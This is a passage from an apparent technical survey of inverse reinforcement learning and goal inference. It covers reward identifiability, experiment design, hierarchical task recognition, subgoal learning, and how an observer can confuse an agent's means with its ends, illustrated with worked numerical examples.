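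They also show that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, and so does the gap between the fitted model and the best one available. Earlier guarantees for that gap shrank only in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many demonstrations tightened them tenfold instead of a hundredfold. But more demonstrations only help to estimate differences in the weights that affect behaviour, so no number of them can distinguish two sets of weights that differ only by potential shaping.

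### When the ambiguity does no harm

Skalse and Abate analyse the ambiguity for the three standard behaviour models: optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum entropy. A Boltzmann-rational agent's policy shows how far each action falls short of the best one in the same state, but again does not determine the values of the states. An optimal agent's policy reveals even less. If the dog were optimal, it would go out every time, and any reward that made going out better, by whatever margin, would fit. An observer can therefore learn more from a somewhat erratic agent than from an optimal one, provided that the observer knows what form its errors take.

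The ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. Skalse and Abate prove that this holds under all three models when the observer uses the inferred reward in the environment where it was inferred, but it isn't guaranteed in a new environment.

The observer can even work out how much the agent would lose by behaving differently in the same environment. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the logarithm of the policy, which in the dog's case is reward A, gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, whatever the true reward is. For example, under reward A, going out at once is worth −0.22 and staying in the hallway for ever is worth −16.09. Under reward B, they are worth 15.87 and 0, so the difference is 15.87 in both cases.

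But people often want to predict behaviour in new environments. Economists call the problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that patterns in people's behaviour will change when government policy changes. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Rolland, Viano and colleagues, mentions a tax on financial trades as an example. To predict the tax's effect, a government needs to know what investors want from trading, and it can't determine that from a record of trades made without the tax.

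### Designing environments that separate rewards

Watching an agent in other environments can help separate rewards that fit the same behaviour. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, y, that lies on one of the shortest paths. A second maze could show that the agent goes out of its way to pass through y. In a third, x is at least 11 steps away, y is at most 4, and the agent goes to y and stays there. If only x and y are rewarding and the discount factor is 0.8, the reward at y must be at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of the reward at x.

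If the observer can build any environment they like, Amin and Singh prove that a small number of experiments is enough. Their method has two stages:

1. **Find the best and worst states.** The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent choose between staying where it is and moving to the other state in the pair. The preferred states go through to the next round, as in a knockout tournament. A similar tournament finds the worst state.
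2. **Place every other state between them.** In each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there for sure and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. The observer adjusts the odds of the gamble, halving the range of uncertainty each time, until the agent is close to indifferent.

A single environment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. With 100 states and a target accuracy of 0.01, the two tournaments take about 7 rounds each and the gambles take another 7, or about 21 environments in total.

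This shows that experimental ambiguity can be removed in principle, but an observer can't usually arrange for a mouse to be transported at random to the best or worst place it knows. Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only put up walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried at least a thousand combinations of a single maze and a setting of Ng and Russell's method, and even with the best combination, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5. They therefore propose choosing mazes one by one, each time picking the maze that would rule out the most remaining rewards in the worst case. They prove that this rule needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy.

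### How much variation is enough

Amin and Singh's agents are optimal, so each choice shows only which option is better. A noisy agent's choice probabilities also show how much better it is. Cao and colleagues prove that observing a noisy agent in two environments can be enough to determine its reward up to a constant. Observing it under two discount factors in the same environment can also be enough, because a less patient agent gives less weight to the future, which helps to separate immediate rewards from later ones.

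In the table, everything ahead of the dog is worth 0 under reward A, so changing its future makes no difference. Under reward B, the dog goes out only because of what comes later.

| Situation | Chance of leaving under A | Chance of leaving under B |
|---|---|---|
| Original house, γ = 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Flap leads to the shed, γ = 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Original house, γ = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Original house, one step left | 0.80 | 0.11 |

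Ruling out A or B is easier than finding the true reward. Rolland and colleagues give a test for whether two environments are enough to find it. For each state and action, they write an equation setting the reward implied by the first agent's behaviour equal to the reward implied by the second's. The unknowns are the values of every state to each agent, so |S| states give 2|S| unknowns. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't affect behaviour. The observer can therefore find the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients has *rank* 2|S| − 1. The rank is the number of equations left after removing any that are combinations of the others.

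With the garden layout and two discount factors, there are two states, so the required rank is 3. The actual rank is also 3, so the observer can recover the reward. With the garden and shed layouts and a single discount factor, there are three states and the required rank is 5, but the actual rank is only 4. The observer can compare the garden with the shed, but can't compare either with the hallway. A dog that leaves with probability 0.8 in both layouts may dislike staying in the hallway, as in reward A, or it may not mind the hallway and get a reward of 15.87 from going through the flap itself. Observing a less patient dog in the garden layout as well would distinguish these two explanations.

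Rolland and colleagues also checked the condition in larger environments. In a 100-square grid where the agent sometimes slips to a neighbouring square, observing it at slip rates of 20% and 40% satisfied the condition, as did keeping the slip rate fixed and changing the discount factor. The condition also held for all 100 of their randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions.

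Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the method will work with real data. Suppose the observer watches two dogs with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89. The rank is still 3, but with reward B the second dog goes out with probability 0.79 instead of 0.80, and the observer would need about ten thousand observations to detect the difference. Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can also change the rank, so Rolland and colleagues calculate how large a safety margin the observer needs.

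The comparison also relies on the strong assumption that two agents want exactly the same things and differ only in patience or circumstances. If the impatient dog also likes gardens less, the equations will have no solution or give the wrong explanation for its behaviour. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one agent while its environment changes. This avoids comparing different agents, but it requires the agent to adapt fully to each change.

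### Making do with one environment

A deadline can substitute for a second environment. With one step left, the dog has no time to enjoy the garden, so its choice depends only on the immediate rewards of going and staying. Cao and colleagues prove that watching an agent as its time runs out can determine the reward up to a constant. The reward must stay the same throughout, the observer must know what the final state is worth to the agent, and the agent must be able to reach every state and vary how long it spends in each. In the dog's case, observing its behaviour with two steps left and with one is enough, provided the dog knows about the deadline.

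Observers can also narrow the possibilities by assumption. If the dog's reward depends only on where it is and not on what it does, a 0.8 probability of leaving in the original house implies that the garden is worth 1.76 more per step than the hallway. This rules out A and B, but only because the observer assumed that the flap itself was neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The dog's behaviour would fit this assumption whatever its probability of leaving.

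Economists often fix the reward of one action in each state, for example by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. Van der Laan and colleagues show how to calculate the one reward that satisfies such a rule. Unlike a choice of units, the choice of rule can change the observer's predictions. If the observer sets the reward to zero both for staying in the hallway and for being in the garden, the whole attraction of going out is assigned to going through the flap, which gets a reward of 15.87. This is a claim about what the dog values, and it leads to different predictions from reward B when the flap leads to the shed.

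### Things the agent cannot influence

Some rewards cannot be told apart no matter how many environments we observe the agent in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an *exogenous* variable, whose next value depends only on its current one. The weather is one example. A sailor may love sunshine or be indifferent to it, but if she can't affect the weather, her enjoyment of it is the same whatever she does. We therefore can't tell from her choices whether she loves sunshine.

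This kind of ignorance often doesn't matter for prediction. An observer who is wrong about how much the sailor enjoys sunshine can still predict where she will sail, as long as the weather remains outside her control. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition, which tests whether every reward that fits two observed environments would also produce optimal behaviour in a given third one. If so, the observer doesn't need to watch the agent in the third environment, because doing so would not rule out any more rewards.

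In an experiment on a grid where wind pushes the agent around, the reward was never identifiable. Once four agents with different wind patterns had been observed, observing more added no information. But the rewards that still fitted the behaviour were good enough to train an optimal agent for a new wind pattern.

The same thing happened in a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The model had 400 states, so identifying the reward required a rank of 799, but the actual rank was 552. The rewards that fitted the firm's behaviour at two levels of randomness in productivity nonetheless gave correct predictions for a third level, at least fifteen times as high as either. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (the firm's output, capital and investment), they could recover the weights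 exactly.

### A known goal with unknown beliefs

These methods assume that the observer knows how the agent expects its actions to turn out. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show that without this knowledge, an observer who knows the agent's goal may still be unable to predict its choices. They assume that the observer can see how well the agent is doing by its own standards, and that the agent is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where it is observed. The observer does not know the agent's *world model*, its beliefs about what causes what.

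In one of their examples, an AI system that wants patients to recover chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In the observed data, 40% of patients have a particular blood pressure level. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half of them. A hospital now wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone this level. It seems natural to expect the system to choose treatment 1.

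But the system may believe anything about how the other 60% would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure. It might believe that treatment 1 would help none of them and treatment 0 would help all of them, which makes the overall success rates 40% for treatment 1 and 20% + 60% = 80% for treatment 0. Or it might believe the reverse, which makes them 100% and 20%. The expected advantage of treatment 1 is therefore between −0.4 and 0.8, and the observer can't rule out either choice.

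Bellot and colleagues prove that these limits are exact. Whenever their formula fails to rule out a choice, there is a world model that fits all the data and makes that choice at least as good as the alternatives. The limits are tighter when the new conditions were common in the old environment. For example, if more than two-thirds of the original patients had had the relevant blood pressure, with the same success rates, treatment 1 would have been better even in the worst case. Data from several environments also tighten the limits. But if the system knows that something has changed and doesn't know how, we can't rule out any choice from its past behaviour.

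Some of a system's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, even in the original environment. On one common definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have turned out equally well for them had they belonged to a different group, such as another race or gender. Bellot and colleagues show that any behaviour is consistent with the system believing its decisions are fair in this sense, so an observer could never establish from behaviour alone that it meant to be unfair.

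The limits also widen if the agent's goal differs from the one the observer has in mind. Suppose the system has its own criterion for health, which is met at least 90% of the time when a patient's test results indicate health. The expected advantage of treatment 1 could then be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the system's criterion relates to the test results, the expected advantage could be anywhere from −1 to 1, the full range of possible values.

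## Recovering subgoals and task structure within one episode

Someone making soup picks up an onion, chops it and puts it in a pot. The goal of making soup explains all of these actions, but a helper in the kitchen also needs to know which subgoal the cook is working on. Handing over a carrot would help if the cook is still preparing vegetables, but the stock would be more useful if that part is over. To recover this structure, an observer has to work out which actions belong together, what each group achieves and what remains to be done, often while the task is still under way.

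### Two ways to represent structure

A *task network* is a set of tasks with rules about which must come before which. Some tasks are actions the agent can carry out directly. The rest are compound tasks, each with one or more *methods* for replacing it with smaller tasks. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of making soup, which a method might replace with picking up an onion, chopping it and cooking. Once only actions are left, the agent has a plan. One goal can lead to many plans, because a task may have several methods and the network may leave the order of some steps open.

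An *option* is a multi-step routine that an agent can choose as if it were one action. It consists of the states in which the agent can start it, a rule for what to do while it is running, and the probability of stopping in each state. For example, a taxi driver might have an option for driving to the station that can start anywhere in town and stops at the station. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) treats an ordinary action as an option that stops after one step, so an agent can mix routines with single actions.

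Task networks suit tasks with necessary parts, such as following a recipe, while options better describe how an agent saves planning effort. Cundy and Filan describe someone who crosses a city by taxi or on foot because both have worked before, but never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which might be quicker. An observer who assumed this person had considered every possibility might conclude that they like sitting in taxis.

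### Recognising a task from its first steps

In 2018, Höller and colleagues published a goal recogniser that uses task networks. For each candidate goal, it uses a planning program to look for a plan that achieves the goal and includes the observed actions in the right order. It counts a goal as possible only if such a plan exists. It doesn't estimate how probable each goal is, and when several are possible, it returns the one whose plan takes the least effort.

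Zhang and colleagues use Bayes' rule instead, as in the inference of a single goal. To calculate the likelihood, they model how a goal leads to the observed actions in three stages:

1. The agent *decomposes* the goal into actions by choosing a method for each compound task. A Boltzmann rule makes cheaper methods more likely.
2. The agent *orders* the actions. At each step, it chooses at random among the actions that it can carry out and that the network allows next.
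3. The observer *observes* some of the actions without knowing how far through the plan the agent is, so the calculation covers every possible stopping point.

Suppose a cook can make soup from a tin in three actions or from scratch in five, and she chooses each method with probability proportional to exp(−β × its number of actions). With β = 1, she cooks from scratch with probability 0.12. If she can then start with either the onion or the carrot, she picks up the onion first half the time. If she is equally likely to have done any number of the five actions, from none to all of them, the chance that she has done exactly one is 1/6. So the probability that an observer has seen her pick up the onion and do nothing else is 0.12 × 0.5 × 1/6, or about 1%.

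Adding up the probabilities of every plan for every goal would take too long, so Zhang and colleagues approximate the likelihood with a ratio. The numerator is the probability of the best plan that fits the observations, including the probability of observing those actions. The denominator is the probability of the best plan for the same goal, whether or not it fits. If the ratio is low, an agent with that goal must have passed up a better plan.

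This can reverse the older recogniser's answer. Suppose goal 1 has two plans, costing 4 and 7, and goal 2 has one plan, costing 9. The observed actions fit only the plans costing 7 and 9. The older recogniser picks goal 1, because 7 is less than 9. But an agent with goal 1 would have had to ignore the plan costing 4, while goal 2 has no cheaper plan. In a simplified version of the framework, the ratio depends only on the difference in cost. With a temperature parameter of 1, it is e^−(7−4) = 0.05 for goal 1 and e^−(9−9) = 1 for goal 2. If the priors are equal, goal 2 has a probability of 1 / 1.05 = 0.95.

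The same reasoning applies to the alien that ignored a shortcut in the maze experiments. It works only if the observer knows which plans the agent could have used. If the agent had not known about the plan costing 4, both ratios would be 1 and the goals would be equally likely.

Zhang and colleagues tested the framework in a simulated kitchen with 5 starters, 30 main dishes and 5 desserts, which can be combined into more than 1,000 meals. The table shows how often each method identified the right meal from the first part of a plan.

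| Method | 20% of plan | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New framework, top choice | 10.5% | 44.0% | 75.5% | 80.3% |
| Older recogniser | 6.0% | 32.6% | 80.9% | 91.5% |
| New framework, any of top three | 19.8% | 71.8% | 97.4% | 96.3% |
| New framework, top choice, some actions missing | 4.9% | 21.8% | 59.5% | 66.0% |
| Older recogniser, some actions missing | 4.0% | 22.0% | 73.0% | 86.0% |

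The new framework's top choice is right more often than the older recogniser's answer when both have seen 20% or 40% of the plan, and less often at 60% and 80%. When a random fifth of the actions are missing, the new framework is slightly ahead at 20% and behind or level after that. Zhang and colleagues point out that the simulated cooks always followed an optimal plan, which suits the older recogniser. This is a fair explanation for the later results, but it also means the test can't show which method would do better with real cooks. They emphasise the much higher top-three results, but these allow the new framework three guesses and the older recogniser only one.

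The simplified version, which uses only differences in cost, was right 6.0%, 32.6%, 80.9% and 91.3% of the time. These figures nearly match the older recogniser's, so cases like the one with costs of 4, 7 and 9 seem to have made little difference in this kitchen. The full version's early advantage must come from the other parts of its model, such as the number of ways to decompose and order a task.

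The framework is also limited to ranking five goals, which it finds by repeatedly querying the planner for the next-best explanation. When 20% of the plan was visible, the right meal was among these five only 22.3% of the time. The framework was slower too, averaging 23.9 seconds per case compared with 5.1.

It did better on Monroe, a standard set of plan-recognition problems with ten types of goal. After a tenth of the plan, its top three guesses included the right goal in 65% of cases, compared with 30% for the older recogniser. Both reached 100% after 30% of the plan, because most of the goals in Monroe require different actions early on.

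Real cooks also do things unrelated to the recipe. Zhang and colleagues took a plan for spaghetti carbonara that the older recogniser had identified correctly and inserted one extra action, adding milk to a second pot. The recogniser then inferred that the cook was making carbonara and vanilla pudding. When the extra action was adding spaghetti to a third pot, it returned no explanation. In the new framework, an irrelevant action lowers the probability of carbonara without reducing it to zero. Zhang and colleagues proved this mathematically but could not test it, because it requires a planner that can insert actions from outside the network, which they did not have.

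### Adding up routines the observer cannot see

When an agent uses options, the observer also doesn't know which routines it chose, because the observer sees only its individual moves. Cundy and Filan extend Bayesian IRL to this case, assuming that the agent chooses among options by a Boltzmann rule.

Suppose a driver goes one block north and then one block east to the bank. At the start, he had a 0.3 probability of choosing the routine "go to the bank" and a 0.4 probability of choosing the single move north. After a single move north, he would have chosen east with probability 0.5. The routine contributes 0.3 to the likelihood of the trip, and two separate moves contribute 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, for a total of 0.5. Given the trip, the probability that he used the routine is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. These numbers depend on what the driver wants, so the observer calculates the likelihood for each possible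 reward and then applies Bayes' rule.

A longer trip has far more explanations. In a 20-step path, one option could end and another begin at any of 19 points, so there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 ways to divide it, and more explanations if several options could cover the same stretch. Cundy and Filan's procedure lists every option sequence that fits the path, and they warn that the list can grow exponentially. They consider discarding unlikely sequences along the way, but this is safe only if the observer is very confident in their model of the agent.

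The observer can avoid listing every way to divide the path. In *Inferring and Learning Subgoal Sequences*, Asif and Ziebart calculate the probability that each point on a path is a subgoal by working along the path in both directions. At each point, they store the total probability of all the ways to divide the path before it, and another total for the path after it. The 20-step path has over half a million divisions but only 210 different stretches, so the work grows with the square of the path's length. The method works because the probability of one stretch does not depend on how the agent divided the others. This independence also holds in Cundy and Filan's model once the observer has settled on a reward and a set of options.

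Not knowing which options the agent has is harder to deal with. In a 5-by-5 grid with four directions, there are 4²⁵, or about 10¹⁵, rules that assign a direction to each square, and a driver's options could be any collection of them. Cundy and Filan make the problem manageable by assuming that the driver has at most three options, each leading to one of 16 squares near the grid's landmarks. This leaves 697 possible sets of options, few enough to average over.

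They tested the method on a simulated taxi driver who collects passengers at one landmark and drops them off at another. The driver loses 1 point for each move and earns 20 for a successful trip, but up to five squares carry no penalty, perhaps because he enjoys those streets. The observer has to work out which squares these are. The driver's routines are useful but not perfect. For example, he might get to landmark B by driving to his workplace next door and then going one square west.

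After five trips, the method gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for ordinary Bayesian IRL. In another version, where the observer knew the driver's options, the new method kept giving the true reward a high probability as the number of trips increased, while the probability from ordinary Bayesian IRL fell towards zero. An observer with the wrong behaviour model can therefore become more misled with more data. But these tests considerably favoured the new method, because the simulated driver planned exactly as it assumed.

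Cundy and Filan also tried the method on people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. They used the model to distinguish the player's target from a random article equally far from the current page, given the first part of a game. Adding options for reaching common pages, such as "United States" and "Europe", increased its average accuracy from 62% to 66%. Guessing would give 50%, so the improvement is useful but modest. A method that used hand-crafted features of the articles was more accurate.

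The model fitted best with about 150 of these options. Cundy and Filan find it plausible that a typical player knows one or two hundred topics well enough to navigate to them expertly. But the test measured only how well the model predicted targets, so it is weak evidence that players have those particular routines. Cundy and Filan also excluded games in which players clicked the back button, where players' plans probably failed most often.

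### Learning the subgoals

Cundy and Filan's observer starts with a short list of places the options might lead to. Other methods learn the subgoals from the agent's paths. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2016) does this for workers in a simulated warehouse. Each job has a destination and one or more lists of items to collect on the way, and the worker follows one list per trip. Workers also pick up extra items if this doesn't make the trip longer, so an item a worker collects may not be on the list.

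A detour to an item is strong evidence that the item is on the worker's list. A worker could pass an item on the shortest route by chance, but repeated trips can still reveal that it is on the list. Suppose a worker with nothing to collect from the middle row is equally likely to pass any of its three items on each trip. The probability of passing item 5 on all eight trips would be (1/3)⁸, or about 1 in 6,600, so item 5 is probably on the list.

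The model also uses a prior that favours lists the worker has already used, which keeps it from adding a new list for every trip. If the first seven trips all used the same list, the prior probability that the eighth used a new one is 0.015 / 7.015, or 0.2%. The model will therefore add a list only if the existing one explains the new trip very badly.

Nakahashi and colleagues showed 29 people eight paths for each of 22 jobs and asked them how many lists there were and what was on them. The model's answers had a correlation of 0.973 with theirs, compared with 0.644 for a version that considered each path separately and 0.495 for one that assumed every item on a path was intentional. In a simulation, a helper that used the model to decide which item to fetch was soon doing almost as well as one that knew the lists. Like the maze experiments, the experiment with people shows that their inferences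 resemble the model's, but here the experimenters had already told them about the lists and the possible items.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) considers subgoals that could be almost anywhere. An earlier method assigned each action to a subgoal without considering when the action happened, so it had trouble distinguishing a clumsy movement from a change of plan. Šošić and colleagues assume that actions close together probably share a subgoal. One version of their model uses closeness in space, and the other uses closeness in time.

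The usual Boltzmann rule favours subgoals near the end of the recorded path, even though the recording may have stopped before the agent reached its subgoal. It also favours corners and edges because they are harder to leave. Rating each action on a scale from the worst available action to the best reduces both biases.

To test the time-based version, Šošić and colleagues guided a robot arm by hand through eight tasks, such as moving between markers in a loop. The method's errors in locating the subgoals were over 70% smaller on average than the earlier method's, and in most tasks the typical error was about a centimetre. But the researchers had defined the correct subgoals by dividing the recordings themselves, and they acknowledge that their divisions were somewhat subjective near the transitions between subgoals.

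Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, look for changes in what an animal wants. Their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, assumes that the animal switches between a fixed number of intentions, each with its own reward, and that its next intention depends only on its current one. The algorithm starts with a guess at the rewards and estimates which intention the animal had at each moment. It then uses those estimates to improve its guess, and repeats both steps.

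Zhu and colleagues applied it to mice in a labyrinth with 127 locations, one of which had water. For mice with restricted access to water, a model with two intentions best balanced fit and simplicity. A "thirsty" mouse went straight to the water, and a "tired" one returned to the entrance and stayed there. The thirsty intention was more likely early on and the tired one later. Mice with free access to water had an "exploring" intention in place of the thirsty one. This difference makes the labels more believable, because the algorithm did not know which mice were short of water.

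The method predicted the mice's behaviour better than a rival in which the reward changes gradually. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that animals switch abruptly between intentions. However, in a simulated test, their method beat the rival even when both had only one intention and so could not represent switches. Some of its advantage may therefore come from estimating rewards better.

An agent's movements can also show where one part of a task ends. *HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) divides demonstrations at points where the pattern of motion consistently changes. Parallel parking, for example, consists of pulling up and backing in. A car in the same position may need to do either, depending on whether it has already pulled up, so *HIRL* adds a record of completed subgoals to the state. A learning program using the resulting rewards reached an 80% success rate at parking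 after 32% fewer steps than one using rewards from maximum entropy IRL.

More recent work continues in both directions. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) divides robot demonstrations into an unknown number of skills and assumes that a skill ends in similar states each time. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) recovers *reward machines*, which track an agent's progress and change its reward from one stage of the task to the next. The observer does not see the rewards or the stages.

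### One sequence, many structures

Even a short sequence of actions can have many plausible structures. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (Xing, Lin and Lieberman, 2026) gives the example of a user who takes seven actions to make a slide's title bold and set its font size to 36 points. A program with fixed rules divides these into selecting the title, making it bold and changing the size. But each of the six gaps between the actions could be a boundary or not, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to divide them into consecutive groups. The user may well have thought of all seven actions as one step, formatting the title.

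The groups can be useful even if they are not the user's own. Xing and colleagues asked a language-model agent to carry out 43 vaguely described slide-editing tasks. It succeeded on 76.7% with no demonstration, 86.0% with a plain list of a demonstrator's actions, and 90.7% with the same list divided into labelled subgoals. The last two results differ by only two tasks, so the benefit of the grouping is uncertain. Demonstrations in any format made no significant difference on 42 precisely described tasks.

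Subgoals can also nest in different ways. Making soup might consist of preparing an onion (picking it up and chopping it) and then cooking it, or of picking up an onion and then turning it into soup (chopping and cooking it). Both task networks produce the same three actions in the same order, so an observer couldn't learn which was right however often they watched the cook make soup. A recogniser that starts with a task network avoids this problem only because somebody has already chosen the structure. The number of levels is also undetermined. Asif and Ziebart suggest treating a sequence of subgoals as a path and finding higher-level subgoals in it, and an observer could keep repeating this.

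The observer may also have to choose how many intentions there are. Zhu and colleagues studied mice that had to learn which of two spouts was giving water and notice when the correct spout changed. Two and three intentions were both reasonable by the usual statistical criterion. They chose three because it made more biological sense, and called them "exploitation", "disengaged" and "exploration". They see having this choice as an advantage because researchers can decide how much detail they want. That is reasonable if the aim is to summarise the behaviour, but the data did not establish how many intentions the mice had. The mice may even have wanted water throughout and changed only their strategy for getting it.

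An agent with no subgoals could produce the same behaviour. The driver on his way to the bank goes north first with probability 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and makes the whole trip with probability 0.5. A second driver, who has no routines and decides at every corner, would make the trip equally often if he went north with probability 0.7 and then east with probability 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.71. Cao and colleagues' formula gives a reward that would explain these choices, as it does for any such set of probabilities.

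A subgoal model can predict an agent's behaviour well even if the agent doesn't have those subgoals. Šošić and colleagues note that subgoals can reproduce any optimal policy, if necessary by giving every state its own subgoal. In one of their simulations, every state had its own reward, so the agent wasn't pursuing a few separate subgoals. Their subgoal model still predicted its behaviour better than the methods they compared it with.

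### Evidence of hierarchy

Some behaviour, such as detours through familiar places, is nonetheless hard to explain without subgoals or routines, at least if the observer already knows something about the agent's reward. Suppose the taxi driver can reach landmark B in 4 minutes directly or in 6 minutes via his workplace. If he cares only about time and has no routines, with β = 1 he takes the longer route 12% of the time, and the probability that he takes it three times in a row is only about 0.002. If he knows a routine for getting to work and none for getting to B, the detours are much less surprising.

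But the observer may be wrong about the reward. If passing his workplace were worth 4 minutes to him, a driver with no routines would take the longer route 88% of the time. The detours would then show that the workplace matters to him, but not whether he wants to pass it for its own sake. Showing him the direct route could help determine whether he relies on a routine or likes passing his workplace. A driver who relies on a routine would have something new to try, whereas one who likes passing his workplace has already considered the direct route and rejected it.

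A detour can reveal a subgoal even if the agent does not stop there. Asif and Ziebart describe a pedestrian who drops something in a bin without pausing, so his speed doesn't show where one part of the walk ended. In recordings of people walking through a laboratory, their method found a probable subgoal within arm's reach of a bin, on a path that would make little sense as a direct walk to its end. It also found other probable subgoals near the start and end of the same path, which Asif and Ziebart attribute to errors in the tracking software.

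Other tasks can help show how the parts fit together. If the cook also picks up and chops onions for salads, which she doesn't cook, then preparing an onion can be a single part that both recipes share. If we instead group chopping with cooking, we need a separate explanation for the salad. The first structure is favoured because it is simpler, though the cook could still have learned the two recipes separately.

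The most direct evidence is an agent behaving differently in the same place depending on what it was already doing. Suppose the driver sometimes reaches the corner north of his starting point from another street, with no routine under way. If he has the routine for going to the bank, he turns east on only 50% of these arrivals, because the routine isn't adding to his eastward turns. A driver who decides at every corner still turns east 71% of the time. After 50 such arrivals, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points, so the observer could probably tell the two kinds of driver apart.

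Even this depends on how the observer describes the situation. Šošić and colleagues point out that an agent may act differently in the same state because its goals have changed or because it is responding to something the observer has not recorded. The turn east may be easier from one street than from the other. If the state includes the street the driver came from, a driver with no routines can turn east with a different probability from each street and exactly match the behaviour of the driver with the routine.

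## Inferring standing aims, and telling ends from means

An observer who watches a cook for one evening can learn how she makes soup, but not why she cooks. She may want to eat well, save money or use up her vegetables before they spoil. To infer such a standing goal, the observer has to combine many episodes. Even then, aims of very different breadth can fit the same episodes, and an aim that fits all of them may be only a means to something else.

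### Narrow and broad aims

Suppose an observer sees a woman do one household task each Saturday. She may have the narrow aim of looking after her plants, which covers four tasks: watering, feeding, pruning and repotting. Or she may have the broad aim of keeping the house in order, which covers those four and 16 others, such as mopping the floor. Assume for now that she picks at random each week from the tasks her aim covers.

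She waters on the first Saturday, prunes on the second and waters again on the third. This sequence has probability (1/4)³ = 1/64 under the narrow aim and (1/20)³ = 1/8,000 under the broad one, so the evidence favours the narrow aim by 5³ = 125 to 1. If the observer had thought the broad aim ten times as likely beforehand, the odds would still be 12.5 to 1 in favour of the narrow aim. But if she mops the floor on the fourth Saturday, the narrow aim's likelihood drops to zero.

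Psychologists call this preference for the smallest set that fits the examples the *size principle*. It comes from Bayesian models of how people generalise, including one that Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths published in 2001. The broad aim fits all three Saturdays, but it allows so many other tasks that three plant jobs in a row would be a coincidence. By the same reasoning, with equal priors, the probability that her next task has nothing to do with plants falls from 13% after one plant task to 0.6% after three.

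The calculation depends on how the tasks arise. In *strong sampling*, tasks are drawn at random from the set that fits the woman's aim. Suppose instead that her flatmate leaves a note each Saturday naming one task, and she does it if it fits her aim. This is *weak sampling*. An observer who reads the notes can't tell which aim she has from three plant tasks, because she would have done them either way. The tasks she leaves undone are more informative. If she ignores a note asking her to mop the floor, that is evidence against the broad aim.

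Real cases often fall in between. Suppose she chooses freely half the time and otherwise follows a note that is equally likely to name any of the 20 tasks. The probability that she does a given plant task is then 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.5 × 1/20 = 0.15 under the narrow aim and 0.05 under the broad one. For an observer who can't see the notes, three plant tasks favour the narrow aim by 27 to 1 instead of 125 to 1.

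People seem to be somewhat sensitive to this difference. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) tested how people judge which other things share a property. Participants followed the size principle more often when he made strong sampling explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified, but not consistently.

The observer should also allow for exceptions. Suppose that 5% of the woman's tasks are unrelated to her standing aim and could be any of the 20. After three plant tasks and one session of mopping, the narrow aim is still ahead by about 5.5 to 1. The mopping on the fourth Saturday therefore rules out the narrow aim only if the observer is certain that she never does tasks outside her aim.

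The strength of the evidence also depends on how the observer counts tasks. If she has ten plants and watering each one counts as a separate task, the narrow aim covers 13 tasks and the broad one 29. If every task is equally likely, three plant tasks then favour the narrow aim by only 11 to 1. The size principle doesn't determine which way of counting is right.

It also doesn't help when two aims cover exactly the same tasks. The woman may care about the plants themselves, or she may be looking after them to please the flatmate who owns them.

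### Mistaking value for reward

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give a similar example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Alice's AI assistant learns her tastes from her choices, and it sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she enjoys them, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

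In the terms used for the corridor with the locked door, the vegetables may have a high reward for Alice or only a high value. To see how much harm an observer can do by confusing the two, Marklund and colleagues use an environment with three states:

- In the *common state*, the reward is 0. The agent can stay there or try to move on, which succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- At the *means*, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the end, which always succeeds.
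- At the *end*, the reward is a large number M. The agent then returns to the common state.

The agent aims for the highest average reward per step, without discounting. Let M = 20 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the means and one at the end. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible. The worst is to go to the means and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

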